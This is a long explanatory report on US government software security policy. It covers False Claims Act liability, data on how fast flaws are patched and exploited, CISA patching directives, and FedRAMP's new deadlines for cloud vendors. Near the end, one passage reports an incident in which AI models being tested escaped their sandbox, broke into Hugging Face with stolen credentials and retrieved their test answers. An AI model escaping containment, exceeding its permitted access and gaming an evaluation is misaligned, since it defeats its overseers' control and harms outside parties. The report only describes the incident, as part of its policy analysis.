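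CISA's *Software Acquisition Guide for Government Enterprise Consumers* helps purchasing staff who are not security experts assess a vendor's suppliers, development practices, deployment and handling of vulnerabilities. Mackey recommends it because vendors get credit for evidence they already have, such as a FedRAMP authorisation. The guide is voluntary, and contracting officers under pressure to buy quickly on commercial terms have little reason to add its questions to a purchase.

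### What a false promise costs

A vendor that lies to the government about security can face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act even without a FAR rule. The act applies when a company knowingly asks for payment on the basis of a false statement that matters to the government's decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard, so an executive who signs without checking can make the company liable, but an honest mistake does not. A liable company owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 (at 2025 rates) for each false claim.

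Suppose the booking company signs a statement that it scans its code, never does, and sends the parks agency 36 monthly invoices totaling $1.2 million. A court decides that the unscanned program was worth a quarter less than the agency paid, a loss of $300,000. That loss is tripled to $900,000, and 36 penalties at the lowest rate add about $500,000. The vendor would owe $1.4 million, more than the whole contract. But if it had saved $100,000 by not scanning, lying would still save it money on average if the chance of being caught was below about 7 percent, leaving aside legal fees and lost business.

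Whistleblowers raise that chance, because a vendor's engineers can see whether it ran its scanning tools and a buyer cannot. Anyone with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. The Justice Department has also encouraged such cases through its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, launched in October 2021. Mondaq's *Beyond the CMMC* reported four years later that cybersecurity cases under the act had reached a record high.

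Most of these cases concern contractors' own networks, but a few involve products. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims that it had sold agencies video surveillance software with a serious flaw that a security specialist at one of its partners had reported years earlier. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle Justice Department allegations that from 2016 to 2023 it had sold agencies machines with vulnerable software, lacked an adequate product security programme, and falsely stated that the software met cybersecurity standards, including NIST's. The department maintained that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. The settlement did not establish liability. The former Illumina director who brought the case received $1.9 million.

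The Illumina case gives vendors a reason to care about flaws before an attack, which few other parts of American law do. But Illumina paid about 0.2 percent of its 2024 revenue, and the alleged conduct had lasted more than seven years. In December 2025, prosecutors brought criminal charges in a similar case, charging a former product manager at a government contractor with fraud. They allege that she misled officials about the security of a cloud platform that the Army used.

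Neither Cisco nor Illumina had signed OMB's form for the sales in question, so making it optional does not end this kind of liability. But it does reduce the number of specific promises a vendor can break, and it gives vendors a better defence. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that if the government keeps paying a company it knows has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter to the decision to pay. A vendor accused of a false attestation could point to the agencies that bought software without collecting the form, and to OMB's decision that they need not collect it. An agency that wants the threat of liability to be credible can write the form into its own contracts, make payment depend on it and refuse to pay vendors it knows to be in breach.

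## How quickly are known software flaws fixed, and how quickly are they attacked?

A vendor can keep its promise to accept reports of flaws and repair them and still leave its customers exposed for months. The vendor has to write the patch and the customer has to install it, and attackers may start before either has finished. Researchers now have a good deal of data on how quickly flaws are fixed and attacked, though the best-known figures are easy to misread.

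### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher discovers the flaw in the parks agency's surname box and reports it. The vendor writes a fix, checks that it breaks nothing else, and releases the patch, usually with a CVE number and a short public description. The agency tries the patch on a spare server to make sure that bookings still work, then installs it on the servers that visitors use. Attackers may find the flaw at any point in this process. The release helps them, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed.

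Who controls each step depends on where the program runs.

| Step | Program on the agency's own servers | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Anyone | Anyone |
| Fix | Vendor | Vendor |
| Release | Vendor | Vendor, often without an announcement |
| Testing | Agency | Vendor |
| Installation | Agency | Vendor |

A cloud vendor can repair the program for every customer in one afternoon, but the agency cannot hurry the work or easily check it. Automatic updates similarly let the vendor decide when to patch software that customers run themselves, and most computers install the patch before anyone at the agency has tested it. This is dangerous when the update is faulty. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

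Moving software to the cloud does not guarantee quick repairs. The 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* from the telecommunications company Verizon found that suppliers took about a month to fix half of the cases where a cloud account lacked a proper second-factor login, and almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. These are bad settings rather than flaws in code, but a customer depends on the supplier to correct both.

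Vendors can also be slow to write fixes when nobody outside is pressing them. Verizon obtained data on flaws that testing tools had found in companies' own code during development. For the three kinds of flaw that affected the most organisations, companies typically took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws found. They took just over 13 months to fix half of the failures to check what users type in, which are closely related to the surname-box flaw. Vendors presumably move much faster once attackers are using a flaw.

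Some flaws need fixes from several vendors. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) studied 1,593 flaws in ten common programs, including browsers and document readers. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared. The two patches for such a flaw came out a median of 11 days apart, and as much as 118 days apart. In between, attackers could use the earlier patch to find the flaw in the other program.

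### Only a quarter fully fixed

Verizon combined scanning data from more than 13,000 organisations to measure how customers repair flaws of any age in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. In 2025, organisations had fully repaired 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent the year before. They had repaired 58 percent on only some computers and had done nothing about 16 percent, up from 12 percent. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

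Full repair is a demanding standard. Suppose the booking program runs on 20 of the agency's servers, and a scanner finds the flaw on all of them on 1 June. Staff patch 18 by 9 June, but nobody remembers who looks after the other two, which stay vulnerable until 14 July. By Verizon's measure, the repair took 43 days, although staff had patched 90% of the servers in eight days.

The median repair time seems to leave out unfinished repairs. Verizon counted KEV flaws at 13,773 organisations, but its chart of repair times covers only 10,597, and the rest probably had no completed repairs to time. A median over all the flaws would be far longer, since nearly three-quarters of them were still not fully repaired when the study ended.

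The 32-day figure and the later 43-day figure may not be comparable either. When the previous year's report came out, SecurityWeek gave 32 days as the figure for VPNs and other equipment that connects an internal network to the internet. The fall in the share of fully repaired flaws is therefore better evidence that patching got worse.

### If open flaws halved every 43 days

Security analysts often describe patching with a half-life, the time it takes for the number of open flaws to halve. If the number halves every H days, the share still open after t days is (1/2)^(t/H). With a half-life of 43 days, 95 percent of flaws are still open after 3 days (the shortest federal deadline), 80 percent after 14 days, and 38 percent after 60 days.

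Verizon's 43-day figure measures how long an organisation takes to repair its last affected computer and seems to omit unfinished repairs, so it is not a half-life. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion scanning records that allow a more direct check. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* counts each flaw on each computer separately, includes those never fixed, and measures time from when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog. The table compares Qualys' records for the year to October 2025 with two models.

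| Days after listing | Open if flaws halve every 43 days | Open with two groups of computers | Open in Qualys's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 66% | 68% |
| 28 | 64% | 35% | 35% |
| 91 | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| 182 | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 9% | 9% |

The 43-day curve overestimates how many computers are still unpatched in the first month and greatly underestimates how many remain so at the end of the year. The other model fits much better, and its numbers were chosen to fit the data. In that model, 14 of every 100 affected computers already have the patch when CISA lists the flaw. Another 66 are well maintained, and the number of these still unpatched halves every 14 days. The last 20 are neglected, and the number of these still unpatched halves only every 320 days.

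Real organisations do not divide so neatly, but a mixture like this would explain why patching starts fast and then almost stops. Between days 280 and 364, the share of flaws still open fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Qualys attributes this to unclear ownership, old systems and restrictions on when staff may change them. A rough calculation from its records suggests that about three-quarters of the time computers were exposed during the first year came after day 28. Faster testing would do little to shorten that time, because someone first has to find the neglected machine and decide whether to patch or replace it.

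### The same speed and a longer queue

By the measure in the table, Qualys's customers patched more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. After 28 days, 35 percent of the flaws were still open, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. For flaws that customers did fix, the median time from detection to repair was nine days in both years. The number of records rose from 296 million to 527 million. Qualys concludes that security teams worked as fast as before but had too much to do.

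This is probably broadly right, but the nine-day median leaves out flaws that customers left open, so it would stay the same if they had given up on the hard cases. The 78 percent growth in Qualys's records may also overstate the growth in work. In Verizon's wider data, the number of KEV flaws the typical organisation had to fix rose 45 percent, from 11 to 16. Some of the difference may come from customers scanning more of their computers.

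In all four years, roughly 60 percent of the flaws were still open a week after detection. Verizon suggests that this might be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that more staff and better tools cannot overcome. Organisations can patch individual flaws faster, as the State Department did with Internet Explorer and the Air Force did in response to WannaCry. But both had singled out one flaw for urgent treatment, which no organisation can do for every flaw at once.

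runZero (2026), in a commentary by Tod Beardsley, a former head of CISA's vulnerability response section, draws the conclusion that organisations must choose. He considers it nearly impossible, even for at least half of the best security teams, to fix every known exploited flaw within a week. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues for Qualys that only automated repair can close the gap. Both companies sell products that fit their advice, but the two recommendations are compatible, since an organisation can automate routine patches and save its staff for the difficult ones.

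### Attacks that start before the patch

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, estimates the average time between a patch's release and attackers' first use of the flaw it fixes. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and to about minus seven days in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). A negative figure means that, on average, attacks began before the patch was released. Security specialists call a flaw attacked before its patch exists a zero-day, because the vendor has had no days to fix it.

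The average can be minus seven days even if attackers usually strike after the patch. For example, if they attacked nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would be minus seven. The reported average also covers only flaws that attackers used, a small minority of those that vendors disclose.

The evidence that attackers now exploit flaws sooner is much stronger than the evidence for how much sooner. Measurements vary widely. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites the Zero Day Clock, which found that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to about four hours in 2024. Its figure for 2018 is twelve times Mandiant's. Any series that groups flaws by year of disclosure will also exaggerate the fall, because attackers have had many years to start exploiting a flaw from 2018 but little time to start exploiting a recent one.

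Attackers were moving faster than customers could patch long before AI could help them. Nappa and colleagues followed 8.4 million computers over five years and found that, by the time an exploit came out, the median share of vulnerable computers with the patch was at most 14 percent. Programs that updated themselves were patched significantly sooner.

Fast patching still helps against a zero-day, because attackers rarely all start using a flaw at the same time. Help Net Security describes a 2025 flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that at least two groups of attackers used before Microsoft had a patch. Three more groups began using it after the patch shipped. An organisation that patched immediately could have kept those three out, though the earlier groups might already have got in.

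Attackers also keep using old flaws. Verizon found evidence that they had used 991 of the 1,526 flaws in the KEV catalog over the previous year. They used nearly half of the 991 almost every day, and four-fifths of that group had CVE numbers from before 2024, so customers had had about two years to patch them. Verizon estimates from a model that the chance of a new attack within 30 days falls by about half after a month without attacks, halves again by three months and again by about nine. After roughly a year, it is no higher than for a flaw that has never been attacked. A customer with limited time might therefore do better to fix an old flaw that attackers are using now than a newer one they have abandoned.

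More break-ins now start with a software flaw. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that attackers got in this way in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent the year before, which made it the most common route for the first time. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers had used in 2025, compared with 71 the year before, although better detection could explain part of that increase. The other 69 percent of breaches in Verizon's data began with stolen passwords, phishing and other methods, which even perfect patching would not have stopped.

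### What AI has changed in 2026

Researchers and vendors were already reporting more flaws before AI tools became good at finding them. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, reports that submissions to the US vulnerability database rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and by about another third in early 2026. Part of the growth comes from more software and more people looking for flaws. But AI also makes reports easier to produce, and people still have to read them. According to the paper, the free data-transfer program cURL and a scheme run by the company HackerOne both stopped taking reports from outside researchers because they could not handle the volume.

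NIST, which runs the database, no longer adds a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry. According to Resilient Cyber, NIST has marked about 29,000 entries awaiting analysis as "Not Scheduled". A small organisation that relied on NIST to tell it whether a flaw affected its software now has to get that information from the vendor or pay a security company for it.

Attackers use AI as well, mostly for things they already knew how to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical user sought help with 15 different techniques. Of the requests about getting into a victim's systems, 32 percent concerned exploiting flaws. Less than 2.5 percent of the techniques Verizon observed were rare. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, who may be less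 skilled than those it missed, and it ends before the stronger models of spring 2026 came out. Verizon wrote most of its discussion of AI and flaw-finding in February, but added that by April leading experts were intently watching AI's results in finding flaws and writing exploits.

AI matters most just after a patch comes out, when attackers can turn the published fix into a working exploit. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks, and many organisations planned their testing around that delay. Resilient Cyber reports that an autonomous system called MOAK built working exploits for 174 of 178 flaws from the KEV catalog, in 21 minutes each on average and without human help. Attackers had already used all of these flaws, so the system may have benefited from published descriptions or exploits. An attacker would still have to find vulnerable organisations and get past their other defences.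 But an agency that spends a week testing each patch can no longer assume that attackers will need that long to build an exploit.

AI could also help defenders. A vendor that uses it to check code before release would ship fewer flaws, and tools that propose repairs might shorten the months that companies now take to fix flaws. Verizon found no objective data on how well this works. It advises organisations to prepare for many patches and to expose fewer systems to the internet. In the short run, AI tools are likely to add to customers' work, because they can search decades of old code already in use, and each flaw they find needs a patch that someone must install.

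Customers may also have to act before a patch exists. Suppose an AI tool finds a serious flaw in the programming language that the booking site is written in, and the news leaks before the language's developers finish the patch. The parks agency could take the site down for a few days and lose some bookings, or keep it open and risk a break-in.

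## Can government deadlines make vendors patch faster?

When an agency runs a website, such as a parks booking site, attackers may exploit a flaw before the vendor releases a patch and the agency's staff install it. Since 2015 the US government has tried to reduce that risk with a series of orders that give civilian agencies a fixed number of days to deal with dangerous flaws. The orders bind the agencies and affect vendors only where a contract or certificate passes the deadline on. The most ambitious attempt to do that, for cloud services, takes effect on 7 December 2026.

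### Thirty days, then fifteen

CISA recalled in 2021 that before 2015, agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix serious flaws. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, responded with BOD 15-01, which gave agencies 30 days to deal with each critical flaw that the department's scanners found on systems open to the internet. An agency that missed the deadline had to submit a plan, then monthly updates until it resolved the flaw. The department also sent each agency a weekly list of its unresolved flaws. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) gives the results for the first four years.

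| Year beginning 21 May | Critical flaws closed within 30 days | Median days to close | Average days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

These numbers come from the department's own scans, so they are more trustworthy than the reports agencies wrote about their Windows settings. The department credited the improvement to clear expectations, since agencies had never had a time limit for critical flaws before. The effect of the time limit is hard to separate from that of the weekly lists, because every agency got both. The first year probably also looks worse than it should, because agencies were clearing a backlog of old flaws.

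Officials blamed the poor fourth year on a 35-day partial government shutdown, which sent home many of the people who fix flaws. The shutdown probably explains only part of the drop. If scanners found flaws at an even rate, and agencies fixed on time none of those found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, those 65 days would account for 18 percent of the year's flaws. The on-time share would then have fallen from 85 percent to about 70, but it fell to 61. Staff may have returned to a backlog, or the order may have become less effective over time.

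BOD 19-02 replaced the order in April 2019. It cut the limit for critical flaws to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for "high" flaws, the next category down. Agencies had been fixing only about half of critical and high flaws on time, according to budget papers reported by MeriTalk. No one seems to have published yearly results for BOD 19-02 like those in the table.

### When the vendor controls the setting

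Some orders in the same series depended on vendors' cooperation. BOD 18-01 told agencies to switch off an outdated encryption method, 3DES, on their mail servers by February 2018. More than 50 agencies could not do it because their email vendors did not let customers turn the method off. Seven months after the deadline, the department granted these agencies a temporary exception and negotiated with the vendors on their behalf. GAO found that one vendor began to retire 3DES in February 2019, without a firm end date, and that by June another had released a tool for switching it off.

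The vendors did drop 3DES, about a year late. The whole industry was abandoning it, so the government may have had little to do with the change. But the case shows that ordering customers to fix a problem has limits, because more than 50 agencies with the same legal duty could not change a setting on a service they paid for.

In 2016, another directive, BOD 16-02, gave agencies 45 days to secure firewalls and similar network devices against hacking tools that targeted them. Agencies had dealt with about half of the devices after six months and finished in October 2018, almost two years late. Many devices were so old that agencies had to replace them, which takes longer than installing a patch. The department couldn't check the work because its scanners couldn't detect devices inside agencies' networks.

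### A deadline for flaws under attack

The first orders ranked flaws by a standard severity score, but attackers do not choose flaws by that score. In 2021 they broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers by combining four flaws, none of which had the top rating. BOD 22-01, issued that November, therefore tied deadlines to the KEV catalog. It gave agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months for older ones, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), an explainer by Tenable, which sells scanning tools. CISA soon settled on three weeks for most new entries.

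An agency that used its full three weeks would often be patching after attacks had started. CISA estimated that attackers were using 42 percent of known exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75 percent within 28 days.

CISA reported in 2023 that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of catalog flaws, counting each affected machine separately. It also reported that the share of flaws agencies left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent. That share fell by 31 percent among the state and local governments and infrastructure companies that had volunteered for CISA's scanning service but had no duty to meet the deadlines. CISA did not give the starting shares, but if both groups had begun with half of their flaws open that long, agencies would have ended at 14 percent and the volunteers at about 35 percent.

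This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison that the government has published, and it favours the deadline. Both groups had CISA's scans and the same public catalog, but only one was bound by the order. The volunteers probably differed in other ways, though, with smaller budgets and fewer staff. According to The Record, CISA also told Congress that agencies' exposure through catalog flaws reachable from the internet shrank by 79 percent between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, even though the catalog grew.

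*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used external scans by the security ratings company Bitsight, which covered more than a million organisations worldwide and about a fifth of the catalog. Federal agencies met CISA's deadlines 63 percent more often than other organisations, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week limit, agencies met the deadline 53.6 percent of the time and others 34.2 percent. Agencies were legally required to meet these most urgent deadlines but still missed almost half of them, and CISA imposed no penalty for doing so.

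The broader government sector, which includes states and towns, was among the slowest to patch, so being part of government doesn't fully explain the federal agencies' lead. Size might explain some of it, because federal agencies tend to be large, large organisations patched faster in Edwards's data, and the comparison does not appear to adjust for size.

CISA also argues that its deadlines changed what private companies do, citing a "cascading effect" and noting that organisations fix catalog flaws 3.5 times faster than other flaws. This matches Edwards's medians of 174 days for catalog flaws and 621 for others. These medians are far longer than those for scanning companies' customers because Bitsight also sees organisations that hardly patch at all. But catalog flaws are more severe than average. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, the catalog ones were fixed 2.6 times faster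 if critical, 1.8 times faster if high, and no faster if medium. Private companies may also hurry because attackers are using a flaw, which is why CISA listed it. The influence on private firms is plausible, but the evidence for it is much thinner than for agencies.

### Four questions

CISA replaced both the 2019 and the 2021 orders with BOD 26-04 on 10 June 2026. Its officials wanted agencies to "patch smarter, not harder", because AI was helping people find flaws faster and customers were already falling behind. For each flaw on each system, an agency now asks whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attack can be automated, and whether an attack would give total control of the system. An attack that reveals all the information on a system counts as total control.

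CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, so an agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. The sixteen combinations of answers lead to the following time limits, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out in full. An asterisk means the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

| System and attack | In catalog, total control | In catalog, partial control | Not in catalog, total control | Not in catalog, partial control |
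|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable | 3 days* | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, not automatable | 3 days* | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 3 days* | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, not automatable | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

For example, the surname-box flaw is on a public site that the parks agency runs on its own servers. An attacker can exploit it with a script to get visitors' names and addresses, but not access to the rest of the system. The agency has 14 days to patch the flaw if no one has used it yet. Once CISA adds it to the catalog, the limit drops to three days. If the agency then takes the site off the internet, the limit returns to 14 days.

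The asterisk is there because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance suggests a timetable for the three days. Staff would identify the affected systems within two hours of the catalog entry, save evidence that a restart would erase, install the patch within a day, and write up their findings by the end of the third day. An agency that patched first and investigated later might destroy traces of the intrusion.

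CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1 percent of its flaws had to be patched within three days and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, expected agencies to use the time they save on the 60 percent to patch the urgent flaws faster. Beardsley, the former CISA official at runZero, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Both could be right, because at that rate an agency with a million open flaws across its computers would have 10,000 to fix within three days, though one patch may close hundreds of them.

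Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, called the directive's deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and noted that it does not address attacks that begin before CISA lists a flaw, or flaws for which the vendor has no patch. The second omission matters most for whether deadlines make vendors patch faster. CISA can tell an agency to install a patch in three days, but the directive does not limit how long the vendor takes to write one. The directive can even ease the pressure on a vendor, because customers may leave low-ranked patches uninstalled for years with the government's approval.

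### Passing the deadline to cloud vendors

Agencies can pass the deadline on to their cloud providers by renegotiating contracts one at a time, whereas FedRAMP can change the rules for every certified service at once.

In April 2026, after a CISA directive about attacks on Cisco security devices, FedRAMP (2026) set an emergency deadline for cloud providers. Providers that had found no sign of an intrusion had to install Cisco's updates by 11:59 p.m. on 24 April. Those that had found signs of one had to report it to CISA and their customers.

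The permanent rules apply the same logic to every flaw. The old process relied on monthly scans, which can miss a dangerous flaw for weeks. FedRAMP originally planned to give providers until January 2028 to comply. Now a provider that is not ready on 7 December 2026 can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will tell every agency about the plan. From 7 March, the penalty is revocation.

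FedRAMP's earlier guidance focused mainly on flaws with public CVE numbers, which are usually in software that the provider got from someone else. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) covers any weakness in the service, including mistakes in the provider's own code that nobody outside knows about. The deadline for fixing those mistakes includes the time the vendor takes to write the fix. Verizon found that companies typically need more than a year to fix half of the input-checking mistakes that their own tests find, so the wider coverage could be a larger change than the three-day limit.

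### One flaw through the table

FedRAMP certifies services in classes from A to D, with the strictest rules for D. A provider that finds a flaw first rates the harm it could do to agencies, on a scale that FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) defines:

- N1 and N2 mean minimal or narrow effects on one or more agencies.
- N3 means a disruptive effect on one agency.
- N4 means a disruptive effect on several agencies or a debilitating effect on one.
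- N5 means a debilitating effect on several agencies.

The provider then judges whether attackers could probably exploit the flaw and whether an attack from the internet could reach it. The time limits below start when this evaluation ends. Each cell gives the limit for Class C first and Class D second.

| Rating | Likely exploitable, internet-reachable | Likely exploitable, not internet-reachable | Not likely exploitable |
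|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days / 12 hours | 4 days / 1 day | 16 days / 8 days |
| N4 | 4 days / 2 days | 8 days / 8 days | 64 days / 32 days |
| N3 | 16 days / 8 days | 32 days / 16 days | 128 days / 64 days |
| N2 | 48 days / 24 days | 128 days / 96 days | 192 days / 192 days |

Suppose the booking company runs its program as a cloud service for the parks agency and the forest service, and one of its engineers finds the surname-box flaw. A leak of visitors' addresses would disrupt both agencies, so the rating is N4. If only the parks agency used the service, the rating would be N3, and a Class C provider would have 16 days instead of four.

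The database that holds the addresses sits behind a firewall and has no connection to the internet. The flaw still counts as internet-reachable, because whatever a visitor types in the surname box passes through the website to the database. The company therefore has four days in Class C and two in Class D. FedRAMP uses almost the same example.

If the company adds a filter that stops the dangerous characters before the program processes them, an attack from the internet no longer reaches the flaw, and the limit rises to eight days in both classes. If the company can show that nobody is likely to exploit the flaw, it has 64 days in Class C and 32 in Class D.

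A provider can meet a limit without removing the flaw by lowering its harm rating, for example by encrypting the addresses so that a thief would get little. The longer limit for the lower rating then applies. But FedRAMP expects providers to remove flaws in the KEV catalog by CISA's due date, even if they have already blocked the attack. A flaw that the provider has neither removed nor fully mitigated after 192 days becomes an "accepted vulnerability", and the provider must explain to its customers why it remains.

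FedRAMP gives Class C providers five days from detection to evaluate a flaw and Class D providers two, so the surname-box flaw could stay as it is for nine days in Class C and four in Class D without the provider missing a deadline. FedRAMP says CISA has confirmed that providers who follow FedRAMP's rules will meet or exceed what BOD 26-04 requires. But both periods are longer than the three days an agency would have if a program on its own servers had an exposed, automatable flaw that gave total control.

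### The temptation to downgrade

Changing one answer from "likely exploitable" to "not likely" extends a four-day deadline to 64 days, or a two-day deadline to 32. The provider gives that answer about its own product, when an honest answer would mean a weekend of work. The provider also sets the harm rating. In Classes C and D, it should treat and report a likely exploitable, internet-reachable flaw rated N4 or N5 as a security incident. An engineer who chooses N3 instead gains 12 days in Class C and avoids an awkward message to customers.

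CISA left agencies less room for this, since it answers three of its four questions itself. It could do that because the flaws were public and in products that many agencies use. Only the booking company knows how its surname box works, so FedRAMP can hardly avoid asking the company.

FedRAMP also has a good reason to let providers judge which flaws are urgent. Most of what scanners find is not exploitable in practice, and a rule that treated every finding as urgent would make the dangerous ones harder to spot. FedRAMP's safeguards against misjudgement are partial. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. Each month, they must tell their customers how their ratings have changed and which flaws are overdue. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgement will count against a provider's certification.

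That warning works mostly after someone has broken in through a flaw that the provider had dismissed. A company that wrongly calls 50 flaws unexploitable but is never breached through them looks the same in its reports as one that judged them correctly. FedRAMP also recommends that agencies generally limit their reviews to flaws that are overdue or accepted and rated above N2, so they may never review a flaw that the provider has rated too low. FedRAMP could use the monthly reports to check providers' ratings more effectively. When many services contain the same flawed component, it could compare their ratings and question the provider that stands out. It could also count how often flaws that a provider called unlikely to be exploited later appeared in the KEV catalog. Neither check would catch a misrated flaw in the provider's own code.

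The Federal News Network commentary *What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026) summarizes the incentive as "Evidence buys time." This is good advice and mostly good for security, provided the evidence comes from testing the flaw rather than from a well-written memo.

### "Should" and "must"

FedRAMP requires providers to look for flaws, evaluate them and report them, but it says only that they *should* meet every time limit in the table. In technical rules of this kind, "should" lets a company depart from the rule if it has a good reason. FedRAMP says providers must remove catalog flaws on CISA's schedule unless they have valid technical reasons not to.

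A strict limit would cause trouble when a provider is waiting for another company's patch, as the agencies with the email problem were, or has a fix that fails its tests. The provider would have to break the rule, install a bad patch or shut the service down. The April order could say "must" because it covered a few named flaws that already had finished patches.

Because FedRAMP says that providers "should" meet its deadlines, a late provider can argue that it has broken nothing. FedRAMP describes the limits as maximum times and threatens to revoke the certification of services that do not follow its rules, but a company that evaluates its flaws, misses its deadlines and explains each delay in its reports might well satisfy those rules. Pressure to patch faster then has to come from customers who read the reports. The wording probably affects lawsuits as well. Hiding a late fix makes a provider's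 report false, which is much closer to what the False Claims Act punishes than missing a recommended deadline is.

### "I don't want you in the federal marketplace"

Many providers told FedRAMP that they lacked the resources to deal with a known, exploitable, internet-facing flaw within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said at a conference on 23 July 2026 that companies that approach security this way should not be in the federal marketplace or sell their software to anyone (Nextgov, *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out*, 2026). He did not announce new penalties or name any providers.

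Waterman pointed to an incident that OpenAI had explained two days earlier. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service they could reach and got out. They then used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and collected the answers to their test. They carried out thousands of actions over a weekend.

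This is good evidence that attacks can now move faster than security staff who work office hours. It is weaker evidence for patching deadlines, because the models used unreported flaws, for which no patch could have existed. Quick detection, fewer stored credentials and better separation between systems would have helped more. Waterman also talked about detecting attacks and told companies to stop separating their compliance staff from the engineers who build the product. *Compliance theater is over* (2026), a Nextgov commentary by a veteran of federal systems work, called his line right and overdue.

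The vendors' objection has some merit. A company that promises to act within two days needs engineers on call every weekend, which could cost a vendor with few federal customers more than it earns from them. But the rules are less demanding than the objection implies, since a vendor can meet the first deadline by adding a filter or disabling a feature while its engineers work on a proper fix. A company that cannot do even that within four days, for a flaw that strangers can reach, is a poor choice to store visitors' addresses. Private customers would probably benefit from quicker repairs too, since a cloud company has little reason to fix only its government version.

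The threat may be less credible against large vendors. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP authorised Government Community Cloud High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government information, even though it could not verify the service's security, and attached a warning to potential buyers. Revoking the certificate of a small booking service inconveniences two agencies, but large providers know that revoking the certificate of a service that much of the government uses for email would hurt the government at least as much as the vendor. The first months after 7 March 2027 will show whether FedRAMP applies its rule to any large provider.

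### What haste costs

Patches sometimes break things, and a shorter deadline gives an agency less time to test them first. The best-known failure of a fast update is CrowdStrike's in July 2024. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The file contained new instructions for spotting attacks, not a fix for a flaw, and CrowdStrike sent it to all its customers at once without first trying it on a small group. The company now releases such files in stages.

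Within one week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. But organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to that patching. CISA's new deadlines are very unlikely to have caused it, since they do not cover national security systems and had not yet taken effect. The outage suggests that the surge in patching is a risk whether or not a government sets deadlines.

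A rough calculation with invented figures shows when an agency should patch without testing first. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 percent chance of taking down an agency's booking site, at a cost of $100,000. Three days of testing would catch three-quarters of such failures, saving $1,500 on average. A break-in would cost $2 million. If attackers are using the flaw and the chance of a break-in is 1 in 500 each day, three days of testing add $12,000 of expected loss, so the agency should patch at once. If the daily chance is 1 in 100,000, the delay adds only $60, so the agency should test first.

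Rushing a patch becomes worthwhile at a daily risk of about 1 in 4,000. Most flaws are probably far below that level and a few far above it, which supports a system like BOD 26-04 that rushes a small share of patches and lets most of them wait. The older orders set much the same deadline for every critical flaw or every catalog flaw, so they rushed some patches that could have waited and allowed too much time for a few urgent ones.

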